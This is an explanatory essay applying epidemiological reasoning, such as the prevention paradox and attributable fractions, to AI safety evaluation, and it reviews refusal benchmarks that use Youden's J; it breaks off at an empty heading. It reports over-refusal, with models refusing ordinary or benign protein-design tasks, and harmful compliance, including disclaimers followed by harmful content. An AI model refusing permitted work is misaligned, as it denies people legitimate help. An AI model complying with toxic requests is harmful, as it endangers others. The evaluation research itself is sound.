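# Measuring AI Safety Across a Population Rather Than One Conversation at a Time

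## From a single reply to a whole population

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for behaviour that could harm people. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of this testing is done one reply at a time. An evaluator sends the model a request and marks the reply safe or unsafe, and the share of safe replies becomes the model's safety score. This is called a per-interaction metric because the evaluator judges each prompt or conversation on its own.

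Epidemiologists who study a drug or a stretch of road want to know how many people in a population are harmed, and how many would have been harmed anyway. The equivalent for AI is the population-level effect, which is the total change in harm and benefit across everyone affected by a system, compared with a stated alternative. This includes people the model refused to help, who may have turned to another source, and people who have never used a chatbot.

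Readers can easily mistake a per-interaction metric for a measure of a population-level effect. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety test sets and criticizes this inference from refusal rates to real-world outcomes. Explaining the error requires some terms from both fields.

### How a test set works

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse because a model that can teach chemistry to a student can also help someone poison people. Most of this training happens in a late stage, after the initial learning from text.

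A test set, or benchmark, is a fixed list of prompts for checking this behaviour. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran the procedure on a large scale. They took prompts from four existing test sets, some of them harmless and some toxic, and put them to 21 models that anyone can download. Each model had to pick its likeliest next word at every step, so that a second run would give the same text. That produced over 7.1 million pairs of prompt and reply, far too many for people to read. Two of the larger models among the 21 therefore doubled as judges, and each gave every reply one of three labels:

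- refusal, where the model declines to engage;
- safe compliance, where it helps and does no harm;
- unsafe compliance, where it produces harmful or discriminatory content.

After that it is all division, and what matters is what goes on the bottom of the fraction. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts the model declines, whatever their kind. The other two basic rates each look at only one kind of prompt (the upright bar means "given"):

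$$\text{harmful compliance rate} = P(\text{unsafe content} \mid \text{toxic prompt})$$

$$\text{over-refusal rate} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt})$$

Suppose a model is tested on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts. It refuses 70 of the toxic prompts, answers 25 harmlessly (for example, by disputing the premise) and answers 5 harmfully. It also refuses 8 of the benign prompts. Its harmful compliance rate is 5% and its over-refusal rate is 8%. Its overall refusal rate is 78 out of 200, or 39%, but this figure is nearly useless because a model that refused 39 prompts from each half would have the same rate. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on refusal and harmful compliance, but nobody would have a reason to use it because it would refuse every benign prompt too.

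Over-refusal can look silly. In an example from Hasan and Biswas, Meta's Llama-3-8B declined to help a user who wanted guidance on building a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Companies now tend to publish figures for both harmful responses and over-refusals. Anthropic, which defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts, reports that its model Claude Opus 5 has high rates of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests and low over-refusal on benign ones.

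The results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Models often hedge, and a reply can begin with a warning and then supply what it warned about. The judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) explicitly counts a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer. A judge that checked only for apologetic opening words would classify the same reply as a refusal.

Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 test sets they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and 68% test only a single prompt and reply at a time. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. The scores also aren't tied to outcomes outside the test. In their example, cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 might not halve the harm users encounter, because nobody has checked how the score relates to that harm.

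### Counting harm in a population

Epidemiologists have had to be careful about denominators for much longer. *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a training course from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains the standard terms.

Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition at a given time, however long they have had it. If 300 of a chatbot's 10,000 users say today that they cannot get through a day without it, the prevalence of that dependence is 3%. Incidence counts only new cases over a period. If 97 of the other 9,700 users become dependent within the next year, the incidence is 1% a year. Prevalence depends on both incidence and how long the condition lasts, so a chatbot that makes a few people dependent for years can have the same prevalence of dependence as one that makes many people dependent for a week.

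An evaluator can calculate incidence by dividing new cases by the number of people at the start, which gives a risk, or by the total time researchers observed them, which gives a rate per person-year. The rate treats ten people followed for one year as equal to one person followed for ten. The CDC warns that this assumption often fails for chronic disease, where risk rises with age. A figure per million chatbot conversations relies on the same kind of assumption, because it treats a thousand people with one conversation each as equal to one person with a thousand.

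Absolute risk is the share of a group that comes to harm over a period. Relative risk is one group's absolute risk divided by another's. *Measures of Association*, part of the same CDC course, uses a hypothetical population of 10,000 that is easy to adapt to chatbots. In the adapted version, 2,000 people use chatbots daily and 100 of them develop some problem (5%), while the other 8,000 use chatbots rarely or never and 80 of them develop it (1%). The relative risk is 5. It would also be 5 if the risks were five in a million and one in a million, so relative risk alone doesn't show how many people are harmed. The low-risk group also has 80 of the 180 cases. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose based his prevention paradox on this kind of arithmetic.

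Exposure is how much contact people have with a possible cause of harm. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours a day has more exposure than someone who asks one question a month. Researchers can measure exposure in users, conversations or time. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven autonomously to turn a count of incidents into a rate. A dose-response curve shows how the size of the effect changes with the amount of exposure.

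Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that moderate AI use may bring benefits and extreme use harms, in which case an average over all users would hide both. They also separate personal exposure, where someone chooses to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, where AI reaches people through institutions and feeds. Someone who has never used ChatGPT may still have an insurer that decides claims with an algorithm, so comparing users with non-users doesn't fully separate exposed people from unexposed ones.

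The last term is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system or without the refusal. A model that gives a burglar lock-picking instructions fails the test prompt, but it adds almost nothing to the burglary if the first page of a web search offers the same instructions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools.

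How to interpret the relative risk of 5 above also depends on the counterfactual. Daily chatbot use might cause the problem, but people who already have the problem may also seek out chatbots, which would make the ratio high even if the chatbots had no effect. Parikh and colleagues raise this difficulty in their sketch of a study on teenagers, chatbots and depression.

### A falling rate and a rising total

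Suppose users have a million conversations a month with a chatbot about sensitive topics such as weapons or suicide. In 2% of them, or 20,000, the model gives an undesired reply, meaning one that its developer's rules forbid. The developer retrains the model, and a year later the rate has fallen to 1%, so the model is twice as safe by any per-interaction metric. Over the same year, though, the chatbot has become popular, and sensitive conversations have tripled to three million a month. One percent of three million is 30,000, so the monthly number of undesired replies has risen by half.

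The total number of undesired replies is the rate multiplied by the volume, so halving the rate lowers the total only if volume less than doubles. If each undesired reply does about as much damage as before, the chatbot now causes more total harm despite its better score. A user deciding whether to open the app should care about the 1%, but a health service that has to deal with the consequences should care about the 30,000.

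Whether the population is worse off depends on what the people behind the extra two million conversations would have done otherwise. If they would have used a website that gave bad answers 5% of the time, they would have received 100,000 bad answers there, so the total across both sources has dropped from 120,000 to 30,000. If they would have asked nobody, the chatbot has added 10,000 undesired replies, along with nearly two million acceptable ones, some of which presumably helped.

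Yu and colleagues make part of this correction for real test sets. They multiply a model's failure rate on a category of request by the share of real queries that fall into it:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence in real use}$$

In WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions, sexual content accounts for 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism for 0.79%. A model that refuses 90% of test prompts in each category looks equally safe in both, but in use it would produce about six failures per thousand total queries for sexual content and fewer than one for violence or extremism. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, but the difference is more than sevenfold, so it would take a large bias to erase it.

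They then add severity, defining expected harm as failure rate times prevalence times severity. Their example is copyright claims against a platform with a thousand daily users. The model fails on roughly 1 in 100 jailbreaks (prompts built to get round its training), about 1 query in 100 is a jailbreak, and around 1 infringement in 1,000 leads to a lawsuit. With some three million queries a year and a typical award near $30,000, the expected cost is about $10,000 a year. Awards within two standard deviations of the mean, on a logarithmic scale, range from $345 to $2.9 million, so the choice of severity can change the estimate by a factor of roughly 10,000. The refusal score is only one of several factors in the estimate, and the formula doesn't account for what the user would have done otherwise.

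Counts of real incidents need the same care. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that a rising count may mean more harmful systems, wider deployment or just more press interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that use is growing substantially faster than recorded incidents, though it relies on an incident index that it describes as very noisy.

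### What a per-prompt score leaves out

Better weighting of test results would fix some of this. But however evaluators weight the prompts, they can't measure where refused users go, the effects of repeated use, or the effects on other people, because none of these happens inside a single reply. Later sections examine whether each of them matters in practice.

A test set records nothing after a refusal, but the user can still rephrase the question, try a rival model, search the web or give up. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, study people choosing between paired models and note that refusals can affect which model a user picks and whether the user makes a risky request at all. The first effect could send people to laxer tools and the second could reduce harm everywhere, but a refusal rate can't distinguish between them.

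Judging replies one at a time can miss the effects of repeated use. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night for a year may receive 365 replies that any judge would pass, and still end the year either more or less isolated. Parikh and colleagues compare short, single-task experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory, which can reveal a mechanism but will miss the effects of a sustained diet. The comparison applies even more strongly to test sets, since most of them involve no user.

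Effects on other people are the hardest to see from inside a conversation. Epidemiologists call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which breaks the usual assumption that each subject can be studied separately. Parikh and colleagues expect interference to be common with AI, because algorithms learn from collective behaviour and one person's use can alter what friends see in their own feeds. It can also happen more directly. A chatbot that writes a convincing hotel review has done an ordinary writing task, but the traveller it misleads was never in the conversation.

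## The prevention paradox and when it applies to AI

In 1981 Geoffrey Rose, who studied heart disease at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, pointed out that a preventive measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person who takes part. He called this the prevention paradox. Epidemiologists also use the name for the underlying fact that most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk, because so many people are at low risk.

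If the paradox holds for chatbots, most of the harm comes from ordinary users in ordinary conversations, and refusing a few dangerous requests can prevent only a small part of it. Whether the paradox holds depends on how small the high-risk group is and how much riskier it is than everyone else, and for some kinds of harm the paradox clearly doesn't hold.

### Sick individuals and sick populations

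Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, separates the question of why a particular patient fell ill from the question of why the disease is common in one population and rare in another. Doctors tend to confuse the two. Rose compared the blood pressure of middle-aged male civil servants in London with that of Kenyan nomads. Blood pressure varied within each group, probably for mainly genetic reasons, but the whole London range was higher. A researcher could fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and still not know why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

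The usual research methods can miss a cause that affects everyone. Rose wrote that if every person smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since only inherited susceptibility would separate the sick from the well. He also gave the real example of soft water and deaths from heart disease. Researchers find no relation between the two within Scotland, where all the water is soft. They find one only when they include the rest of the UK, where some of the water is hard.

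AI could create the same problem. Once nearly everyone in a country has what Parikh and colleagues call ambient exposure, a study within that country may find only that lonely or anxious people fare worse. This would show who is susceptible, but could easily miss any effect AI had on the population's average.

A cause can also matter greatly to a population while predicting little about individuals. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet 95% of the men who did were smokers.

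Rose's example of the paradox is Down's syndrome, which is more common in the babies of older mothers. In the figures he used, the risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30, 13.1 per 1,000 at ages 40 to 44, and 34.6 per 1,000 at 45 and over. In 100,000 births with the same spread of ages, mothers under 30 have 78,000 babies, about 55 of them with Down's syndrome. Mothers of 40 and over have only 1,000 babies, about 14 of them with the condition. The older mothers' risk is roughly 20 times that of the youngest group, but they account for 13% of all cases, while the youngest group accounts for half.

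### Two strategies of prevention

A high-risk strategy means finding the people in most danger and protecting them, as when a doctor screens patients for high blood pressure and prescribes tablets to those who have it. A population strategy means lowering the risk a little for everyone. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (2010) gives the examples of Finland, which halved the salt in processed foods, and Denmark, which banned industrial trans fats.

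Rose saw advantages in the high-risk strategy. The advice fits the person, and both patient and doctor have a reason to act on it. In one of his trials, researchers screened some 20,000 London civil servants and picked out about 1,500 smokers with other risk factors. They counselled a random half of them, and many gave up smoking because they knew they had a special reason to. Any side effects also fall on people who have a lot to gain from the treatment.

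The main weakness is that it is hard to predict who will get sick. In a British heart disease study that Rose cites, the men at highest risk had both the standard risk factors and early signs of heart disease. They made up 2% of the participants, and 22% of them had a heart attack within five years. That is a very high risk, but most of these men had no heart attack in that time, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men.

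A population strategy doesn't need to predict who will fall ill. Rose estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 points would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%. But each person gains so little that even a small risk of harm can cancel the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complication rate was only about 1 in 1,000 a year. Rose therefore argued that anyone who wants to add something new, such as a drug, should have to show that it is safe, whereas removing a harmful exposure, such as polluted air, is probably safe.

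He expected many diseases to need both strategies for a long time, but he gave priority to finding and controlling the causes that make a disease common.

### When the low-risk majority has most of the cases

The total number of cases is the sum, over all groups, of each group's size multiplied by its risk:

$$C = \sum_i N_i r_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of people in group $i$ and $r_i$ is the risk for each of them. Imagine a chatbot with 100 million users. One percent of them face a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of some serious harm, and the rest face a risk of 1 in 20,000. The 1 million high-risk users would have 1,000 cases a year, and the other 99 million would have 4,950.

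Suppose that the developer can either halve the risk for the high-risk group or cut everyone's risk by 20%. Halving prevents 500 cases and the smaller cut for everyone prevents 1,190. But if the high-risk group's yearly risk is 1 in 100 instead, the result reverses:

| Yearly risk in the top 1% | Cases in the top 1% | Cases in the other 99% | Prevented by halving the top 1%'s risk | Prevented by a 20% cut for everyone |
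|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,950 | 500 | 1,190 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 2,990 |

To find the crossover, let $p$ be the share of users in the high-risk group, $r_H$ their risk and $r_L$ the risk for everyone else. The low-risk majority has more of the cases when $(1-p)\,r_L > p\,r_H$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{r_H}{r_L} < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p$ at 1%, the right-hand side is 99. The paradox holds in the table's top row, where high-risk users have 20 times the ordinary risk, but not in the bottom row, where they have 200 times the ordinary risk. It also holds in Rose's Down's syndrome figures, where mothers aged 40 and over have about 1% of births and their risk is about 15 times the average for younger mothers, well under 99.

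Knowing who has most of the cases doesn't settle which measure prevents more of them. Suppose a targeted measure removes a fraction $a$ of the high-risk group's risk, and a population measure removes a smaller fraction $b$ of everyone's. Targeting prevents more when

$$\frac{r_H}{r_L} > \frac{b}{a-b} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If a targeted measure cuts risk by 50% and a general one cuts it by 20%, the targeted measure prevents more cases once the risk ratio exceeds 66. Between 66 and 99, this is true even though most cases are still in the low-risk majority. If the general measure cuts risk by only 5%, the targeted one prevents more cases at any ratio above 11. So someone who shows that most harm comes from ordinary users still has to show that a measure aimed at them works well enough.

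The targeted and general measures also differ in how many people they must reach to prevent one case. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* (2025) uses this figure, called the number needed to treat, to explain the paradox. In the table's top row, it is 2,000 for the targeted measure and about 84,000 for the general one. The general measure lowers an ordinary user's yearly risk from 5 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, a change nobody would notice.

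Epidemiologists have a standard way to combine how common an exposure is with how dangerous it is. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would not occur if the exposed people had the same risk as everyone else:

$$\text{PAF} = \frac{I - I_0}{I} = \frac{p\,(RR-1)}{1 + p\,(RR-1)}$$

Here $I$ is the incidence in the whole population, $I_0$ the incidence in unexposed people, $p$ the exposed share and $RR$ the relative risk. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the 20% who used chatbots daily had five times the risk, so the fraction is 44%, or 80 of the 180 cases. Being in the high-risk group accounts for 16% of cases in the table's top row and 67% in the bottom row. Calling these cases preventable assumes that the exposure causes the extra risk, and the formula doesn't show that it does.

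### Refusals and default behaviour

Nobody appears to have explicitly applied the prevention paradox to refusal rates, so the argument here draws on several sources. Rose supplies the two strategies and the arithmetic. Yu and colleagues argue that a failure rate means little unless it is weighted by real use and severity, and Parikh and colleagues argue for studying exposure across populations. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) comes closest to applying Rose's work to generative AI, but it deals with AI-written health messages about alcohol, tobacco and drugs. *Defensive AI* (Gringras) adds that cautious answers can do harm by leaving things out.

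Refusal looks like a high-risk strategy, in which a test picks out the dangerous cases and leaves the rest alone, as in medical screening. The model may do this sorting itself. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) points out that a separate classifier may instead trigger the refusal when it detects a harmful topic.

The AI equivalent of a population strategy is a change in a model's default behaviour, meaning how it acts in conversations that no filter would flag. This includes how readily it agrees with a user, whether it admits uncertainty, and whether it encourages someone to keep chatting late at night. Making a model slightly less flattering changes a very large number of conversations by a small amount. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, makes a similar argument about opinions, saying that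 because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

Rose's high-risk strategy is only loosely comparable to an AI model's refusals. The strategy selects people, whereas a model refuses individual requests, and one person can send both dangerous and harmless ones. Rose's high-risk patients also have a reason to cooperate, because they are the ones who might fall ill. Someone asking how to poison a relative is not the likely victim and has a reason to look for a way around the refusal. The comparison fits better when a user asks about suicide, since the user is also the person in danger. Even then, how much harm a refusal prevents depends on where the user goes next.

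Refusals also affect low-risk users, because a broad refusal rule stops many harmless requests. Such rules tend to grow broader, as has happened with the treatment of blood pressure. *The Limits of Reductionism in Medicine* (2006) reports that up to 30% of coronary artery disease develops in people with normal pressure. To catch the missed cases, an American guideline committee lowered its treatment threshold from a diastolic pressure (the lower of the two readings) of 105 in 1977 to 90 in 1980 and later to 85. Epidemiologists call this a pseudo-high-risk strategy, which treats more and more people individually without addressing the causes of the disease. A developer who adds a refusal category after every missed harm is doing much the same.

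Changes to default behaviour can run into the same problem as clofibrate. Gringras reports that most leading models hedge when a layperson asks about symptoms but give a physician the full clinical picture for the same ones. Hedging may protect some people from bad advice, but it may also keep someone with a dangerous condition from learning about it. In the worked example, a 20% cut in everyone's risk prevents 1,190 cases, about 1.2 per 100,000 users. If the new default also did equally serious harm to 1 user in 80,000, it would cause 1,250 cases and leave users worse off overall. A trial with 10,000 participants would probably include no one harmed in this way. By Rose's reasoning, a developer who adds warnings should have to produce more evidence of safety than one who removes flattery.

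People may also respond to a safer product by taking more risks. Wilde proposed in 1982 that people keep to a level of risk they are used to, a theory called risk homeostasis, and *Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies it to AI. Someone who trusts a more reliable chatbot may stop checking its answers, which would make the gain in safety smaller than the lower error rate suggests.

Population strategies are in one respect better suited to AI than to medicine. Rose worried that people wouldn't change their diet or wear a seat belt for a tiny personal benefit. A developer can change a model's default behaviour for every user at once, without asking any of them to do anything, though a mistake in that change would also reach every user.

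### Harm concentrated in a few people

The crossover condition shows how the paradox can fail, and researchers have argued over whether it fails for alcohol. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) uses drinking as its standard example and attributes most of the disease burden to moderate drinkers, because there are so many of them. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* mentions minimum alcohol prices among the controversial policies this reasoning supports.

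Critics answer that the result depends on how researchers sort the drinkers and which harm they count. Someone who drinks little during the week and gets very drunk on Saturday has a moderate weekly average. If that person falls down the stairs on Saturday night, researchers who classify drinkers by their average will count the injury under moderate drinkers, while those who classify them by single occasions will count it under binge drinkers. Liver cirrhosis differs from such injuries because its risk climbs steeply with long-term heavy drinking and most cases occur among heavy drinkers.

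The same choices would affect any claim about chatbots. Sorting users by average weekly hours could hide the person who uses one only during a crisis, but then all night. The size of the high-risk group also matters. If analysts count the top 10% of users as high-risk, that group accounts for most cases when its risk is more than 9 times everyone else's. If they count only the top 0.1%, its risk has to be more than 999 times everyone else's. Usage records can show how concentrated chatbot use is, but harm may be more or less concentrated than use.

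Even when harm is highly concentrated, a high-risk strategy depends on finding the right people. In the bottom row of the table, halving the high-risk group's risk prevents 5,000 cases. If screening finds only half of the group, the strategy prevents 2,500, fewer than the general measure's 2,990. Rose's heart disease figures suggest that poor screening is a realistic worry, though it's probably less of a worry when a user explicitly asks for a nerve agent.

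### One case that outweighs the rest

These counts weight every case equally. Suppose that each of the 5,950 yearly cases in the top row is a death, and that there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one user, with the model's help, starts an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The epidemic's expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, more than everything else combined. Halving that chance would save 5,000 expected lives a year, so strict refusals on biological weapons would be very valuable even if they had no other benefit.

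This objection holds for the harms it describes, but it makes the answer depend on a probability that nobody can measure from past cases. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year, and everyday cases again account for most of the expected harm. In either case, almost every year would have no such epidemic.

Fewer failures don't guarantee less harm. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, gives the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. Chalk lets her climb higher first, so it makes the fall worse. A safety measure could likewise make an eventual failure worse by preventing early failures until an AI system has become more powerful. The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that failure is certain and that a more powerful system will do more damage when it fails. It doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot error that a developer can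 find and fix. But it does show why we need to measure how severe failures are as well as how many occur.

Much of the work on refusals concentrates on disasters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* focuses on large-scale harms such as cybercrime, chemical or biological weapons, and advanced persuasion. A high-risk strategy makes sense for weapons by Rose's own arithmetic. It suits persuasion less obviously, because a model that slightly shifts millions of people's opinions could do large-scale harm without any one conversation looking dangerous.

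Varma (2026), a public health physician, considers the probability of an extinction-level event from AI low today but not zero, and believes the mental health risks of emotionally persuasive systems are already present. Public health agencies have always had to prepare for rare catastrophes while dealing with everyday harm, and Varma thinks AI requires doing both at once.

### Harmless doses

The case for a population strategy also assumes that small exposures do some harm. Suppose high-risk users spend 200 minutes a day with a chatbot and everyone else spends 10. If risk is proportional to time, a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 for high-risk users implies 1 in 20,000 for everyone else, as in the worked example. Now suppose that the first 30 minutes a day are harmless, and that risk then rises in a straight line to the same 1 in 1,000 at 200 minutes. The 99 million other users then have no cases,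 and the yearly total falls from 5,950 cases to 1,000.

If there is no threshold, getting everyone to spend 20% less time would prevent 1,190 cases. If there is one, the same change would prevent about 235, all among heavy users. Halving the heavy users' risk would prevent 500 cases either way. A study that followed only heavy users couldn't distinguish between the two situations, because their risk is the same in both.

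*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on environmental regulation, describes how regulators have handled this problem with radiation. Since the 1950s they have assumed that any dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon this assumption. President Trump later told it to reconsider in an executive order that cited no new evidence. Different assumptions can change estimates of risk at low doses by orders of magnitude, so whoever chooses the assumption has considerable power over the result.

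The essay acknowledges that the radiation comparison has limits. Radiation behaves the same way every year, while a small change to a model can alter its safety, so a dose-response curve for one chatbot may not hold for the next. The curve may not even slope in one direction. If moderate use is beneficial, as Parikh and colleagues suggest it may be, persuading everyone to use chatbots less would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Trials of repeated use are the natural way to study the curve's shape.

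### Who gains from a measure for everyone

A measure can lower average risk and still widen the health gap between rich and poor. Dockweiler and colleagues take this objection from Frohlich and Potvin, who argue that people with more resources may benefit more easily from a population measure. A chatbot that ends every medical answer with advice to see a doctor helps people who can get an appointment, but people who can't afford one get advice they can't follow and less information than they might have had.

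The answer depends on how much effort a measure requires from people. Finns benefited from less salt in their bread without having to read a leaflet. Similarly, a model that invents fewer drug doses helps everyone who asks about them, whatever their education or income. But equal exposure doesn't always mean equal risk. Dockweiler and colleagues note that alcohol does more harm to poorer drinkers even at the same level of consumption. A developer who sorts users only by hours of use would miss this kind of difference.

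The algorithmic prevention paradox is the concern that an AI system that writes a different message for each drinker can become more and more relevant to individuals while leaving the price and availability of alcohol unchanged. The argument is still theoretical, although tests have been proposed. A system that doesn't change prices may still persuade many people to drink less.

### Whether safety engineering can handle it

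The last objection is that, although AI may harm whole populations, safety engineers may not be able to assess such harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) examines system safety, a field that developed around industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its engineers identify a hazard, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The paper argues that this procedure fails for systemic harms such as discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so engineers can't assess them just by examining a model's outputs.

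They also worry about stretching "safety" to cover everything anyone might want. They quote a comparison with the US workplace safety agency, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers. As a compromise, they expand safety to include psychological harm, defined broadly as emotional or mental suffering or distress. Engineers could then trace its causes and consequences much as they do for physical accidents.

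This is a good argument against giving the whole job to safety engineers, but much of the harm in Rose's arithmetic falls within their compromise. Each case of depression happens to one identifiable person, and it is still a psychological harm when a researcher counts 5,000 such cases. The compromise also covers some harm to people outside the conversation. Fearnley and colleagues describe Dora, an AI system that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. A study of Dora raised the possibility that it would take the easy cases and leave clinicians with only the difficult ones, which would burn them out faster. Testing Dora's replies to patients would not reveal this, but surveying the clinicians might.

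Other fields have methods for harms that the engineers' methods still don't cover. Parikh and colleagues want epidemiologists to measure exposure to AI the way they measure environmental exposures. The epidemiologists would still need a comparison group, and if nearly everyone is exposed, they may have to find one in another country or an earlier year.

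## What refusal test sets show

Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found almost no relation between over-refusal (refusing harmless prompts) and harmful compliance (answering toxic ones). The correlation was −0.03, where −1 would mean a perfect trade-off and 0 means no straight-line relation. If refusal rates were even a rough guide to harm, the models that refused more should have written less harmful text on the same test. Four of the models show how varied the combinations of the two rates are. The figures come from OR-Bench, a test set of mostly harmless prompts that look dangerous, with a smaller number of toxic ones.

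| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, a small Indian model, refused two in five harmless prompts and still wrote harmful content for more than one in ten toxic ones. It also strongly affects the overall correlation between these two rates. Without it, the OR-Bench results for 18 of the other models give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to write harmful content less often. With so few models, that could be chance.

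*Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* (2026), an essay from the research group TAIRC, reports a much stronger link in the earlier OR-Bench results. Among the 25 models tested, those that refused more toxic prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Part of the difference may come from what each team counted. A model that disputes a toxic prompt instead of refusing it scores worse if the team counts refusals, but not if it counts harmful replies. Refusing more probably makes a model somewhat safer on average, but Qwen-2.5-7B matched Llama-3-8B on toxic prompts while refusing about a fourteenth as many harmless ones.

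Refusals are also much easier to measure than harmful replies. Hasan and Biswas's two judge models agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful compliance (0.36). They disagreed most about replies that gave indirect help or began with a disclaimer. On one test set, one judge found harmful content in 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to toxic prompts, and the other in 1.12%.

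### Youden's J

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse the right things. The researchers, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, had noticed that some models refused biology tasks that others completed. In May 2026 they tested 19 models, 18 of them among the most advanced then available.

The test set has 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, for a total of 141 prompts. The three versions ask for the same kind of work and differ mainly in the target protein. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, and the borderline version uses a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version, meaning that the work could serve good or bad ends, uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict US controls. Each model answered each prompt five times, and three other models judged the replies.

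Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. To see which models were discriminating between prompts and which were just refusing a lot, Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, a measure from medical testing that subtracts false alarms from hits:

$$J = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{dangerous prompt}) - P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{benign prompt})$$

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous prompts and 60 of 100 benign ones. Its J is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Another model refuses 80 of the dangerous prompts and 5 of the benign ones, so its J is 0.75, even though it refuses far less overall. A model that refuses either everything or nothing has a J of 0.

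With the dual-use prompts counted as dangerous, J ranks the models very differently from the refusal rate:

| Model | Overall refusal | Dual-use refused | Benign refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 100% | 76.6% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 100% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 81.7% | 3.0% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 17.0% | 3.8% | 0.13 |

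Kimi K2.6 refused the most and barely distinguished between the versions. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh for refusals and first on J. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the number of prompts that the model usually refused rose by 23, and 21 of those were benign. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the higher refusal rate brought no gain on those prompts.

J has its own weighting problem, because it treats a percentage point of missed dangerous prompts as being as bad as a percentage point of refused benign ones. Grok missed 18.3% of the dual-use prompts and refused 3.0% of the benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed none of the dual-use prompts but refused 32.3% of the benign ones. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, Sonnet does better if one miss counts for more than 1.6 false refusals. If users send 99 benign requests for every dual-use one, a miss has to count for more than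 about 160 false refusals for Sonnet to do better. That weighting may be reasonable for some biology requests, and the TAIRC essay argues that institutions in high-stakes fields can rationally accept more false refusals.

The result also depends on what counts as a dangerous prompt. The dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, one asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which someone designing an antidote might also want. Refusing it counts as a hit, but a toxicologist might call it over-refusal. Weidener and colleagues also calculated J with a separate set of 15 prompts that have no such purpose and that any well-behaved model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's J rose from 0.13 to 0.92, while GPT-5.4 Mini's fell from 0.38 to 0.06. Whether Gemini's behavior looks reckless or well judged therefore depends on whether a model should help with the dual-use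 prompts.

### Partial help and inconsistent refusals

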